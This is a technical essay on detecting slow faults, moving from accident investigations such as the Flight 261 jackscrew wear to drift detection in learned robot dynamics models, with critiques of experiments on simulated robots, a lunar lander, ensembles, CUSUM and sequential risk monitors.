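Investigators write long reports about accidents and near misses, not about worn parts that mechanics replace in time. Boeing's records include some of these parts. Of the 214 jackscrew assemblies that one workshop received for overhaul from 1996 to 1999, 13 had end play of 0.045 inches or more. The highest reading was 0.075 inches, almost twice the limit. Delta Air Lines had found that assembly in July 1999, through the same kind of check that failed to protect Flight 261, and removed it.

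Selection also affects how often discounted evidence appears in accident reports. If workers at Prudhoe Bay had investigated the first warning and found the leak, the spill would have been smaller and might have attracted little attention. If they had found a faulty meter instead, nobody outside the company would have heard about it. We therefore can't use these three accident reports to estimate what share of slow faults go undetected, or how often people are right to dismiss a warning.

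The evidence was also less clear in 1997 than it seems in hindsight, when the 0.040-inch reading looks like a warning and the 0.033-inch reading like a mistake. The NTSB compared 64 readings taken on aircraft with later ones taken in a workshop, and the aircraft reading was higher in 45 cases. Workshop readings are probably more accurate, so a mechanic in 1997 would have had some reason to trust the lower figure.

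High readings also led airlines to remove many jackscrew assemblies that were still within the 0.040-inch limit for end play. In 2000, operators sent in 49 assemblies because they had measured end play above their own limits. At least 34 measured 0.040 inches or less in the workshop, although some operators may have used a stricter limit.

Hindsight is less of a problem where staff had evidence against their explanation at the time. Davis-Besse staff knew in 1999 that leakage had not returned to its earlier level after the valve repair, and they were still cleaning boric acid off the coolers. This was enough to show that the valves were not the whole explanation, even without knowing about the cavity.

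## What these results predict for learned dynamics models

Infrequent checks explain much of the damage in the accidents above. They are less of a problem for a robot with a learned dynamics model, because its software can compare a prediction with a new reading many times a second. But a slow fault can still stay within the model's ordinary error, and a model that keeps learning can fit the fault's effects as if they were normal behavior.

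### How learned models differ

A learned model is most accurate where it had plenty of training data, so its error varies with the state. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that errors typically rise late in a sequence and near contacts, and that this background trend can set off a detector even if the anomaly has no effect. Successive errors are also correlated, because a robot in a poorly modelled state is usually still near that state one step later.

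The policy, the rule that chooses the robot's actions, also affects prediction error because it determines which states the robot visits. If a joint weakens, the same policy may take the robot into states the training data didn't cover, which increases the error by more than the fault alone would. If the policy learns to avoid using the weak joint, the error increases by less, which hides the fault.

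A learned dynamics model also takes the current sensor reading as an input. Suppose a model of a cart predicts that 98% of its velocity carries over to the next step. If the velocity sensor reads too high by Δ, the prediction rises by 0.98Δ (an auto-sensitivity of 0.98) and the next reading by Δ, so the bias adds only 0.02Δ to the residual. If the model predicts 50 steps ahead, only 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of the bias carries into the prediction, and the other 64% appears in the residual. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), a set of benchmarks for detecting changes such as mechanical wear, notes that the prediction horizon can affect both how long detection takes and which kinds of anomaly are caught. However, the model's own errors also build up over a longer horizon.

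### Mismatch and the detection delay

The theory predicts that a learned model's mismatch affects the detection delay more than sensor noise does. In the running example, where the mismatch can be anywhere within ±2σ, halving the mismatch would cut the time until an alarm is certain from about 4,000 samples to about 2,000. Halving the noise would hardly change that time. If noise were the only error, halving it would cut the delay from 422 samples to 266. Experimenters could test this prediction by adding artificial sensor noise in one set of runs and training the model on less data in another.

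Only the slow part of the mismatch should affect the detection delay. If a walking robot's model errs by +2σ in one half of each stride and −2σ in the other, the errors cancel over whole strides. If it errs by +2σ on carpet and −2σ on tiles, and the robot spends a week on each, the errors don't cancel within either week. A model's average error on test data is therefore a poor guide to the delay.

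Many detectors for learned models monitor the squared error, which makes small faults harder to find. If the residual otherwise contains only noise, a constant fault of 0.1σ raises the mean squared error by 1%. Reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 then takes about 500,000 samples, compared with 2,500 when averaging the signed residual.

### Frozen and learning references

Only a reference that keeps learning should have a true critical drift rate, below which the average residual never reaches the threshold. With a frozen model, the residual should eventually reach the threshold for any fault that keeps growing, however slowly. The exceptions are a sensor bias that the model carries over completely into its predictions and a fault whose effects the policy avoids.

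A short experiment can make a frozen model appear to have a critical rate. If a run lasts 700 steps after the drift begins and the fault has to reach 4σ to be detected, any drift slower than about 0.0057σ per step goes undetected. In a run ten times as long, the limit is a tenth of that. With a learning reference, the limit should stay roughly the same, so varying the run length would distinguish the two cases.

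### Correlated errors and false alarms

Tests that assume independent errors should raise too many false alarms on learned models. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a long average is 19 times what independence implies. A threshold set at five standard deviations under the independence assumption is then only 1.15 actual standard deviations from normal, and a healthy average has about a 1 in 8 chance of exceeding it, instead of 1 in 3.5 million.

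Engineers can measure the correlation on healthy data and raise the threshold to account for it. For the ramp in the running example, this increases the delay from 422 samples to about 1,130. The correction stops working when the correlation lasts about as long as the fault takes to grow, because the error is then a slowly changing mismatch.

### Agreement within an ensemble

Planners such as PETS use an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This assumes that uncertainty is lower in situations the agent encountered in training, a premise stated in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

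Wear can change how a machine responds in a familiar state. Suppose five networks predict that a joint will move between 0.99 and 1.01 degrees, but wear has reduced the real movement to 0.90. All five learned the old behaviour, so their predictions still agree to within 0.02 degrees, although each is wrong by about 0.1 degrees. The theory therefore predicts that when the dynamics change in familiar states, disagreement between the networks can stay low even as their prediction error rises.

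Some evidence seems to conflict with this. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physical parameters of simulated environments, among other tests, and found that ensembles were the best of three uncertainty methods at detecting unfamiliar conditions. The two results are compatible if changed physics takes the agent into unfamiliar states, where the networks do disagree. Separating the effect of changed physics from that of unfamiliar states would require comparing the networks' disagreement on the same states and actions before and after the change.

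Unfamiliar states can themselves also be useful evidence. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) compares the sequences of states an agent visits by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. This method needs no dynamics model, but a policy that is still learning could change the sequences even without a fault.

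### When a safety guarantee lapses

Some planners turn a limit on prediction error into a safety guarantee. Suppose a warehouse robot plans 20 steps ahead, and its planner assumes that the robot never travels more than 2.5 mm further per step than the model predicts. The robot can then overshoot by at most 50 mm over a whole plan, so the planner keeps it at least 50 mm from any wall. Without a fault, the systematic error lies between −2 and +2 mm per step, depending on the floor and the load, so the assumption holds with a margin of 0.5 mm per step.

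Now the brakes wear, and each day of wear adds 0.01 mm to the distance the robot travels per step. Where the healthy error is +2 mm, the total error passes 2.5 mm after day 50, and the guarantee no longer holds there. The monitor averages the error over each day and sounds an alarm if the average leaves the ±2 mm band. The alarm sounds after day 200 if the healthy errors average zero, or after day 400 if the robot works almost entirely where the healthy error is −2 mm.

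The guarantee therefore stops holding 150 to 350 days before the alarm. By day 400, the error in the worst places is 6 mm per step, or 120 mm over a plan, which is more than twice the clearance. If the wear rate were a tenth as high, that period before the alarm would be ten times as long, but the error at the alarm would be the same.

In general, if the healthy error lies within ±M and the guarantee assumes an error limit of B, the guarantee can fail once the fault exceeds B − M, but the alarm is certain to sound only once the fault exceeds 2M. The alarm is therefore sure to come first only if B is at least 3M. To meet this condition, the robot's planner would have to assume an error of 6 mm per step and keep 120 mm from every wall, which may be impractical in a narrow aisle.

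A better option is to narrow the monitor's band by comparing each place with its own healthy error. If engineers know that error to within 0.2 mm, the alarm is certain to sound by about day 40, ten days before the guarantee lapses. This works only if the healthy errors stay the same over time.

### Monitoring risk over time

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. The test tracks a model's risk, which is the expected value of a loss with a fixed maximum. For the warehouse robot, the loss could be 1 when the prediction error exceeds the assumed limit and 0 otherwise, so the risk would be the share of steps that exceed that limit.

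Before deployment, engineers use healthy data to compute an upper limit U on the original risk. Afterwards they compute a lower limit L on the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began, and update L as new losses arrive. An alarm sounds when

L > U + ε

where ε is the increase they are willing to tolerate. They choose U so that it is too low with probability at most δ₁, and L so that the probability of its ever being too high is at most δ₂. The probability of a false alarm at any time is then at most δ₁ + δ₂.

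An ordinary confidence limit doesn't give this protection, because each new check is another chance of error. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a limit designed to fail 10% of the time on simulated runs of up to 1,000 random yes-or-no outcomes. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they kept recomputing it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure soon passed 10%.

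Their test ignores changes that don't increase the loss. This prevents many needless alarms, but a worn part goes unreported until predictions get worse. The version for drifting data also assumes independent samples, so correlated errors can invalidate its limit on false alarms.

The running risk also rises too slowly under a gradual fault, because it includes all the healthy data since monitoring began, which dilute a recent increase. Suppose engineers tolerate an increase of 5 percentage points, and a fault raises the current risk by 0.01 points per step. The current risk passes the tolerance after 500 steps, but the running risk passes it much later.

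| Healthy steps before the fault | Steps until the running risk passes the tolerance | Increase in current risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1,618 | 16 points |
| 10,000 | 3,702 | 37 points |

The actual alarm comes even later, because L has to allow for chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and sounds the alarm when any test does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Instead, false alarms are on average at least 1/δ steps apart, where δ is each test's false alarm probability, so guaranteeing an average of a million steps between them requires a δ of one in a million.

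*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead, using a method that doesn't need independent samples. The method works like a series of bets that the loss will exceed its permitted average. Suppose violations are permitted in 10% of steps and the monitor starts with 1 unit of wealth. For one choice of bet size, each violation multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each step without one multiplies it by 0.9. If violations occur 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the wealth isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten.

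If violations rise to 30%, wealth typically reaches 10 after about 19 steps, but the same bets take about 340 steps if violations rise only to 15%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that the expected delay is shorter when a shift does more harm.

Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually decayed, using a prediction model trained only on the healthy state. Among the methods that controlled false alarms, the betting method had the shortest detection delays. A plain running average of the losses raised false alarms.

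All these methods need the correct answer for at least some predictions. A dynamics model gets an answer at the next step, but it comes from a sensor that may be drifting. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct answers with many answers from a second model. They calculate the average loss using the second model's answers, then correct it by how much that loss differs from the true loss on samples that have both kinds of answer.

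A robot could estimate risk from its ordinary sensor and correct the estimate with occasional surveys by an accurate, independent instrument. Suppose the sensor's readings imply a risk of 3% overall. On the surveyed steps they imply 4%, but the instrument shows 9%, so the corrected estimate is 3 + (9 − 4) = 8%. This estimate is right on average even if the sensor is poor, provided the surveyed steps are representative.

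In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, with one correctly labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The risk passed its limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method at about step 800. A method that used no correct labels raised no alarm during the test. Even the fastest method was about 160 steps late, because limiting false alarms doesn't limit the delay.

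### Why small steps are easier to follow

Research on gradual domain adaptation treats slow change as an advantage. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) train a classifier on labelled data, then adapt it to unlabelled data that changes step by step. At each step, the classifier labels the new data, and they train a new classifier on those labels. If the step is small, most of the labels are right, so the new classifier is accurate enough to label the next batch.

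They tested this on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and on American yearbook portraits. The labeled portraits were from 1905 to 1935, and the final test portraits were from 1969 to 1973. The table gives the accuracy on the final data.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Adapt directly to the final data | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Adapt to all the unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
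| Adapt step by step | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Step-by-step adaptation requires the individual examples to change gradually, not just the mixture. When Kumar and colleagues mixed in a growing share of fully rotated digits, with none at intermediate angles, step-by-step adaptation reached only 33.5%. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) models the change as a continuous path and reports 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on portraits.

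Errors can still build up over many steps. Kumar and colleagues' bound on the loss at least doubles with each step, so an initial loss of 1% could exceed 100% within seven steps, and they construct a case in which the loss really does grow exponentially. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a much better bound under weaker assumptions. Leaving out constants and a term that shrinks as data accumulate, it is

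final error ≤ initial error + T · Δ + T/√n

where T is the number of steps, Δ the average distance between successive data sets and n the number of samples in each. The product T · Δ is the total distance the data have moved. Dividing the same route into smaller steps doesn't reduce it, and each extra step adds sampling error, so an intermediate number of steps works best. Slow change makes each step easier to follow, but the bound still weakens as the total change grows.

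### When following a drift is safe

In both gradual adaptation and absorption, each change is small enough that the old model still predicts the new data well. They differ in whether the data still describe the world correctly.

Kumar and colleagues mention ageing sensors as one use for adaptation. If a classifier identifies gases from an ageing sensor, the correct label for each gas stays the same as the readings drift, so adapting to the drift compensates for the fault. A dynamics model learns to predict the readings themselves, so its target drifts too.

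Suppose brake wear makes the warehouse robot travel 2 mm further per step. A model retrained on recent data predicts the longer movement correctly, and the planner's guarantee holds again. If instead the brakes are fine but the movement sensor reads 2 mm short per step, the retrained model matches the false readings equally well, and over a 20-step plan the robot ends up 40 mm closer to the wall than predicted. The residual returns to normal in both cases, so low prediction error after retraining doesn't show that retraining was safe.

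Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe the same ambiguity in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, for software that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less or because a fault in the data pipeline replaces their activity with zeros. A change in listening may call for retraining the model, and a fault for repairing the pipeline. They tried two standard ways of estimating the model's accuracy without new labels. One was accurate when behaviour had changed and the other when the pipeline had failed, but each did worse than assuming no change when applied to the opposite case. Their own method relies on monitoring the pipeline directly, which provides evidence that the shifted data can't.

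Engineers can also let the model keep learning but judge it against a fixed standard. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, compare the running risk of a continually adapting classifier with the original model's risk on its original data. This can reveal when adaptation has gone wrong, which they note often happens silently. Their label-free version estimates errors from the model's own uncertainty, so it could miss confident errors. If the method instead used labels from a drifting sensor, it would also miss the absorbed fault.

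A limit on total adaptation would help with both brake wear and sensor drift. The warehouse robot's engineers could let the retrained model's predictions differ from the original's by up to 0.5 mm per step, then require an independent measurement of the robot's movement before the model adapts further. If the sensor were drifting by 0.01 mm a day, the check would come after about 50 days, when the error over a 20-step plan would be about 10 mm. If brake wear were changing the robot's movement at the same rate, the check would come just as often and would also give the engineers a record of the wear.

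## Experiments on gradual drift in learned dynamics models

The theory makes four predictions about learned dynamics models. Model mismatch should delay the alarm more than sensor noise does. Only a model that keeps learning should have a true critical drift rate. Tests that assume independent errors should raise too many false alarms. The networks in an ensemble should still make similar predictions when the dynamics change in familiar states.

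Many experiments on learned dynamics models use sudden changes, as *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) does. Short evaluations often underrepresent gradual hardware degradation, according to the survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026). Hong did test faults that grow, as did Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), both in simulation.

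### Four simulated robots with drifting sensors

Hong trained a policy for each of four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the four-legged Ant. Hong then trained a neural network to predict each robot's next state from its current state and action, and froze its weights. Each test ran for 1,000 steps. The first 300 had no fault and served as the baseline. Over the remaining 700, Hong added an offset that grew by ε per step to the velocity readings, so it reached 700ε by the end. The policy acted on the false readings too. Hong tried 16 drift rates ε from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of settings.

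The experiments used three kinds of detector, all based on the squared prediction error. The first smooths the error and raises an alarm if the smoothed value stays more than z standard deviations above the baseline for W steps in a row. The second measures the variance of the error over 50 steps, and the third compares individual errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline errors.

For every robot and every detector, the share of episodes with an alarm jumped from almost none to almost all over a narrow range of drift rates. The table shows the drift rates at which the jump occurred for different settings of the first detector, and how large the offset would be at the end of a full run.

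| Robot | Squared error when healthy | Drift rate at the jump | Offset after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

The lowest figures may reflect false alarms. Ant's lowest threshold, 0.0001, is also the drift rate that Hong treats as no drift when measuring false alarms, so alarms at that rate could be real or false. For HalfCheetah, Hong's formula for detectors that wait for several consecutive steps implies only about a twofold range. The rest of the range probably comes from detectors that react to a single step, which give many false alarms.

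### Run length and the detection threshold

Hong concludes that the model absorbs drift below the threshold as normal variation. But both the model and the baseline were frozen, so neither could adapt to the drift. A drift that goes undetected for 700 steps might still set off the alarm in a longer run. The sharp threshold in drift rate may therefore be the total offset needed to set off the alarm, divided by the length of the run.

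Hong's measurements make it unlikely that a frozen model carries the whole sensor offset over into its predictions. If it did, the residual would contain only the offset's growth per step, and the model could still have a true critical rate. For HalfCheetah at a drift rate of 0.01, that growth would add only about 0.0001 to a squared error of 0.163. Instead, the error kept climbing, and the power of the error signal rose to about 202 times its baseline.

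The effect of the detector's settings also fits this explanation. If the offset adds its square to the error, the threshold rate should rise with the square root of z, an exponent of 0.5. Hong's fitted exponents are near this value for HalfCheetah (0.43), Hopper (0.44) and Walker2d (0.61), but far from it for Ant (1.35). Hong interprets the exponents as a measure of how often large errors occur when the robot has no fault, but an offset that grows until it crosses a fixed threshold would give similar exponents for the first three robots.

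Hopper has the highest threshold even though its model is the most accurate. It tends to fall soon after the drift begins, and a shorter run would raise the threshold. However, the robots' velocities may differ in scale, so their drift rates aren't strictly comparable.

These results are compatible with the prediction that a frozen model has no true critical rate, but they don't test it because Hong didn't vary the run length.

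### Better models and noisier sensors

Hong also compared networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 hidden units. For HalfCheetah, the squared error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest, yet the thresholds hardly changed. This seems to contradict the prediction about mismatch, since a more accurate model should reveal a fault sooner.

However, the threshold should have fallen by only about a quarter, because a squared error that is 43% lower means a typical error only 24% lower. The 16 drift rates span a factor of 5,000, so each is on average 76% higher than the one before. Hong spaced them more closely near the expected thresholds but could still have missed a shift that small.

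Hong's explanation is that the detector divides by the spread of the baseline errors, which shrinks as the model improves, so the effect of model size cancels out. This works only if the drift's effect on the error shrinks by the same proportion. That could happen if a larger network carries more of the sensor offset into its predictions, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does.

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, compared good and poor measurements on a real robotic crane. They recorded 240 runs with human operators, using two measurement systems for every run. One combined motion capture with motor encoders, and the other used only cameras and was much noisier. In 120 runs, they cut one motor's speed to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of normal in a single step. In another 40, something struck the load or its cable.

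Detectors that relied on prediction error alone had 44% lower average precision, on average, with the cameras. Average precision reflects both missed faults and false alarms. Noise clearly matters a lot on this crane. But the faults were sudden, and Beddow and colleagues' prediction-error score averages only 20 steps, or one second of data, which is too little to remove much noise. It also averages absolute errors, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. A slow fault would leave time to average thousands of signed errors.

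Neither study varied both mismatch and noise while a fault grew, so the prediction that mismatch matters more remains untested for slow faults.

### Drift that swings back and forth

In another experiment, Hong varied the sensor offset as a sine wave with a period of 100 steps. Hong reports that no detector reacted on any robot and calls such drift fundamentally invisible, arguing that positive and negative offsets cancel over each cycle. But the detectors monitor squared error, in which offsets of opposite sign don't cancel. If healthy errors average zero, an offset of −0.5 adds as much to the average squared error as an offset of +0.5.

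The sine wave's small size is a more likely explanation. For the same ε, the steady drift reaches 700ε, while the sine wave never exceeds ε. In Hong's comparison of the two for HalfCheetah, at an ε of 0.01, the steady drift reached 7. The sine wave peaked at 0.01, so it could add no more than about 0.0001 to an average squared error of 0.163. Even the largest sine wave in the study peaked at 0.5, well below the 2.8 that HalfCheetah's strictest detectors needed.

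Drift size doesn't explain everything, since some of Ant's detectors reacted to steady drifts that never reached 0.5. Walker2d's detectors gave false alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift, so they should have raised alarms about as often with a small sine wave, yet Hong reports detection rates indistinguishable from zero. The claim that oscillating drift is invisible needs retesting with sine waves as large as the steady drift.

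### Falls before the alarm

Hopper often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, when the offset had reached 1.25. No detector had raised an alarm by then. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began. At nearly all drift rates, more than 99% of episodes ended in a fall.

However, Hopper fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, so the drift probably caused only about half of the falls. Also, at a drift of 0.05 per step, the main problem is that the detector is too slow. A much slower drift would give the detector more time, and the result would then depend on whether Hopper falls at a smaller offset than the one that sets off the alarm. The warehouse robot in the previous section had this problem, because its safety guarantee lapsed long before the alarm.

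Every detector in the experiments used the same prediction error, so the results don't establish Hong's claim that no internal monitor could catch these failures. A monitor that measured the robot's tilt, or one that used a shorter history, might detect them in time.

### A lunar lander with growing errors in its motion

Mittag and colleagues simulated drift in the dynamics rather than in the sensors. They used LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a policy fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. From step 166 of 500, the software multiplied every change in the lander's state by a factor that rose steadily for 200 steps and then stayed constant. They compare this to a loss of lubricant or a stiffening joint. They trained eight detectors on 30 fault-free runs and tested them on 20 runs with the fault.

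The most accurate detector of gradual drift was PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. Each network in the ensemble predicts a range of possible next states, and PEDM draws several samples from each range. Its score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest sample from any network.

PEDM had an AUROC of 0.869 on gradual drift. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a faulty run is higher than one from a clean run, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Mittag and colleagues took both sets of scores from the same time steps because many detectors' scores rise towards the end of a run even without a fault.

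Yet PEDM's average detection delay was 326 of the 334 steps that remained after the drift began. Runs without an alarm counted as 334, so PEDM probably missed the fault in most runs. For example, one alarm 176 steps after the drift began and none in the other 19 runs would give the same average.

### Good ranking and late alarms

PEDM could get a high AUROC and still raise alarms late, because AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in a set of clean data. Suppose clean scores are usually about 1 but occasionally reach 10. Faulty scores of 3 would exceed nearly all the clean scores, which gives a high AUROC, but they would never reach the alarm threshold of 10.

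Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the clean scores instead, which allows earlier alarms but also more false ones. The fastest detector on gradual drift used statistics such as the mean and slope of recent readings, and had an AUROC of 0.799. It took 81 steps on average to detect the drift, by which time the fault had reached about 40% of its final size.

Some of these early alarms were probably false. The same detector took only 73 steps to raise an alarm for a different fault, a delay in the recorded readings, although its AUROC for that fault was 0.533, barely better than chance. A percentile threshold also makes false alarms likely. At the 99th percentile, for example, a clean stretch of 334 independent scores has a 97% chance of containing at least one. To compare detection delays fairly, researchers would have to set each detector's threshold so that the same share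 of clean runs contains a false alarm.

### Gradual and sudden versions of the same fault

Mittag and colleagues also applied the scaling suddenly. PEDM's AUROC was then 0.927, compared with 0.869 for the gradual version, and the fastest detector took 27 steps instead of 81. The two faults may differ in final size, so these results don't show that slow growth itself makes the fault harder to detect. The scores for the sudden fault match those for a severity of 0.80 in a separate test, which means that each change in state was 2.2 times its normal size. The paper doesn't state the severity of the gradual fault, which is set in a configuration file.

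The separate test still allows a rough comparison. For sudden faults, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 at a severity of 0.1, 0.826 at 0.4 and 0.882 at 0.6. If slow growth does not itself affect detection, the gradual fault's AUROC should equal the average of the sudden-fault AUROCs over the severities it passes through, including the final period at constant severity. That average is about 0.80 for a final severity of 0.6 and 0.84 for 0.8. For the maximum severity of 1, it would be about 0.87 if the trend continues.

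The actual AUROC of 0.869 is close to the highest of these estimates, so the gradual fault seems to be harder to rank only because it is small for part of the run. This makes sense because PEDM uses a frozen model and scores each step separately.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another detector measures disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. Its AUROC averaged 0.720 over nine kinds of fault, against 0.874 for PEDM. PEDM also ranked best on all three faults that scaled the lander's motion, and Mittag and colleagues note that disagreement did worse on faults of this kind.

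The results weakly support the prediction that the networks' predictions can agree while all of them are wrong. The evidence is weak because the faults also send the lander into unfamiliar states, and the study didn't compare disagreement on the same states and actions with and without a fault.

### Why CUSUM did badly

CUSUM performed poorly in two studies, although in theory it should be good at finding lasting changes because it adds up small deviations. Hong reports that it gave false positives more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, and calls it fundamentally unsuited to monitoring these models. In Mittag and colleagues' study, its average AUROC was 0.495, the lowest of the eight detectors.

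Hong doesn't give the CUSUM settings, which strongly affect how often it raises an alarm. A common choice is an allowance of half a standard deviation per sample and an alarm threshold of 4 standard deviations. Even if the errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about every 340 steps, so about 87% of 700-step runs would contain one. A rate above 95% could therefore come largely from a low threshold.

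Correlated errors make this worse. To limit false alarms to 5% of such runs, the threshold has to be about 8 standard deviations if the errors are independent, but roughly 110 if each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. With the higher threshold, CUSUM would take about 220 steps to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, instead of about 15.

The average healthy error can also change during a run. On clean LunarLander runs, a CUSUM score from after step 166 exceeded an earlier one about 64% of the time. If the healthy error rises by more than the allowance, the CUSUM total climbs whether or not there is a fault, so faulty and clean runs look similar at the same time step. Industrial robots have a related problem, because they switch abruptly between waiting, moving quickly and holding a load. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud,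 2026) argues that CUSUM gives false alarms at every such switch.

CUSUM's low average also hides large differences between faults. On at least one of the nine faults, a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps would have flagged only 13% of the clean ones. For gradual drift, Mittag and colleagues say only that CUSUM wasn't the best detector.

These results support the prediction that tests designed for independent errors raise too many false alarms on learned models. They don't show how much of the problem comes from correlation between errors, because neither study separates its effect from that of a changing average or a badly chosen threshold. A high false alarm rate doesn't rule out CUSUM, since engineers can set its threshold from complete healthy runs.

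### Models that keep learning

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) made CUSUM work by comparing a world model's current prediction loss with a moving baseline, the average of the last 100 recorded values. The experiments used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on the model's predictions. Yang suddenly doubled gravity for a simulated walker, or halved the strength of its motors to imitate wear. In three runs with doubled gravity, CUSUM raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change and gave no false alarms before it.

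The moving baseline prevents false alarms by following slow changes in the loss as the agent learns, but it would also follow slow wear. The software records the loss every 100 frames, and the average lags behind by about 55 recorded values. With Yang's allowance of half a standard deviation, the total climbs only if the loss grows by more than about 0.009 standard deviations per recorded value. Just below that rate, the loss could rise by 8 standard deviations over 90,000 frames without setting off an alarm, except by chance. The model also keeps learning, which would reduce the loss. Yang leaves tests of gradual drift to future work.

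After an alarm, Yang's agent discards most of its old experience so that the model learns mainly from new data. This helped after large changes, but when gravity rose by 50%, the agent that discarded most of its old data recovered to a score of about 716, while the one that kept it reached about 900. Slow wear changes the dynamics only slightly at a time, so discarding data at each alarm might do more harm than good.

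Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, show that a learned model can adapt to a fault so well that its loss no longer reveals the damage. They cut the top speed of the motors in one leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third. After the alarm triggered retraining, the model's dynamics loss fell below its level before the damage.

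They also put socks on the rear wheels of a real model car to reduce its grip. The car began to spin in corners, and its reward, a score for driving fast without hitting the track's edge, fell by about 20%. The prediction error averaged over all variables stayed low, even though the error in angular velocity rose sharply. After retraining, the prediction errors returned to their earlier levels, but the car still drove more slowly and earned slightly less reward than it had before the socks were added.

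Beddow and colleagues separate adaptation from monitoring on the crane. One network estimates the crane's current dynamics from the last 64 steps, and another uses such an estimate to predict the next state. They report that prediction error is more sensitive to motor faults if the second network keeps using the dynamics from healthy operation instead of the latest estimate. The latest estimate also identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases with the cameras and 93% with the better measurements. But the estimated motor strength was off by 17 to 18 percentage points on average, so early wear would be hard to see.

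Researchers studying adaptive models usually aim to make the prediction error small. In *ε-WM*, Zhang and colleagues combine a correction that fades within a few steps with one that accumulates. In simulation, this reduced prediction errors by 16% to 34% compared with the best alternative. If a machine is wearing out, correcting the error also removes the signal that a monitor would watch. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for failing hardware. It recommends keeping records of commands, measured responses and hardware configuration.

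These experiments support the idea of absorption, but only for sudden changes. The prediction that a learning model has a true critical drift rate remains untested.

### Cameras and real wear

Tests on image-based models have concentrated on kinds of degradation other than gradual drift. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses ten artificial degradations, including low light, motion blur, lost frames and water drops that stay on the lens for a whole episode. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) adds different kinds and amounts of noise, and sets a threshold five standard deviations from the normal error. A lens that fogs over months would be a different test, because a model that keeps learning could adapt to the fog.

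Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues studied real wear on 21 robots from a car manufacturer's fleet of about 5,000. The records covered up to three years, and five of the robots had confirmed mechanical failures. They monitored the difference between commanded and measured torque at each joint.

Their method treats three successive readings as a point in a three-dimensional grid and records which cells the robot visits while healthy. It then calculates what share of the latest 5,000 points, or about 17 minutes of data, falls in cells it did not visit while healthy. A worn joint can produce new combinations of readings even if each reading is within its usual range. They report that this method outperformed neural networks trained to reproduce the healthy signal, and argue that such networks smooth over differences between the robot's operating modes, which hides early signs of wear.

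This is useful evidence from real machines, but it has limited relevance to learned dynamics models because those networks reproduce a signal rather than predict the next state from an action. The records also give the date of each failure but not when wear began, so they can't be used to calculate a detection delay.
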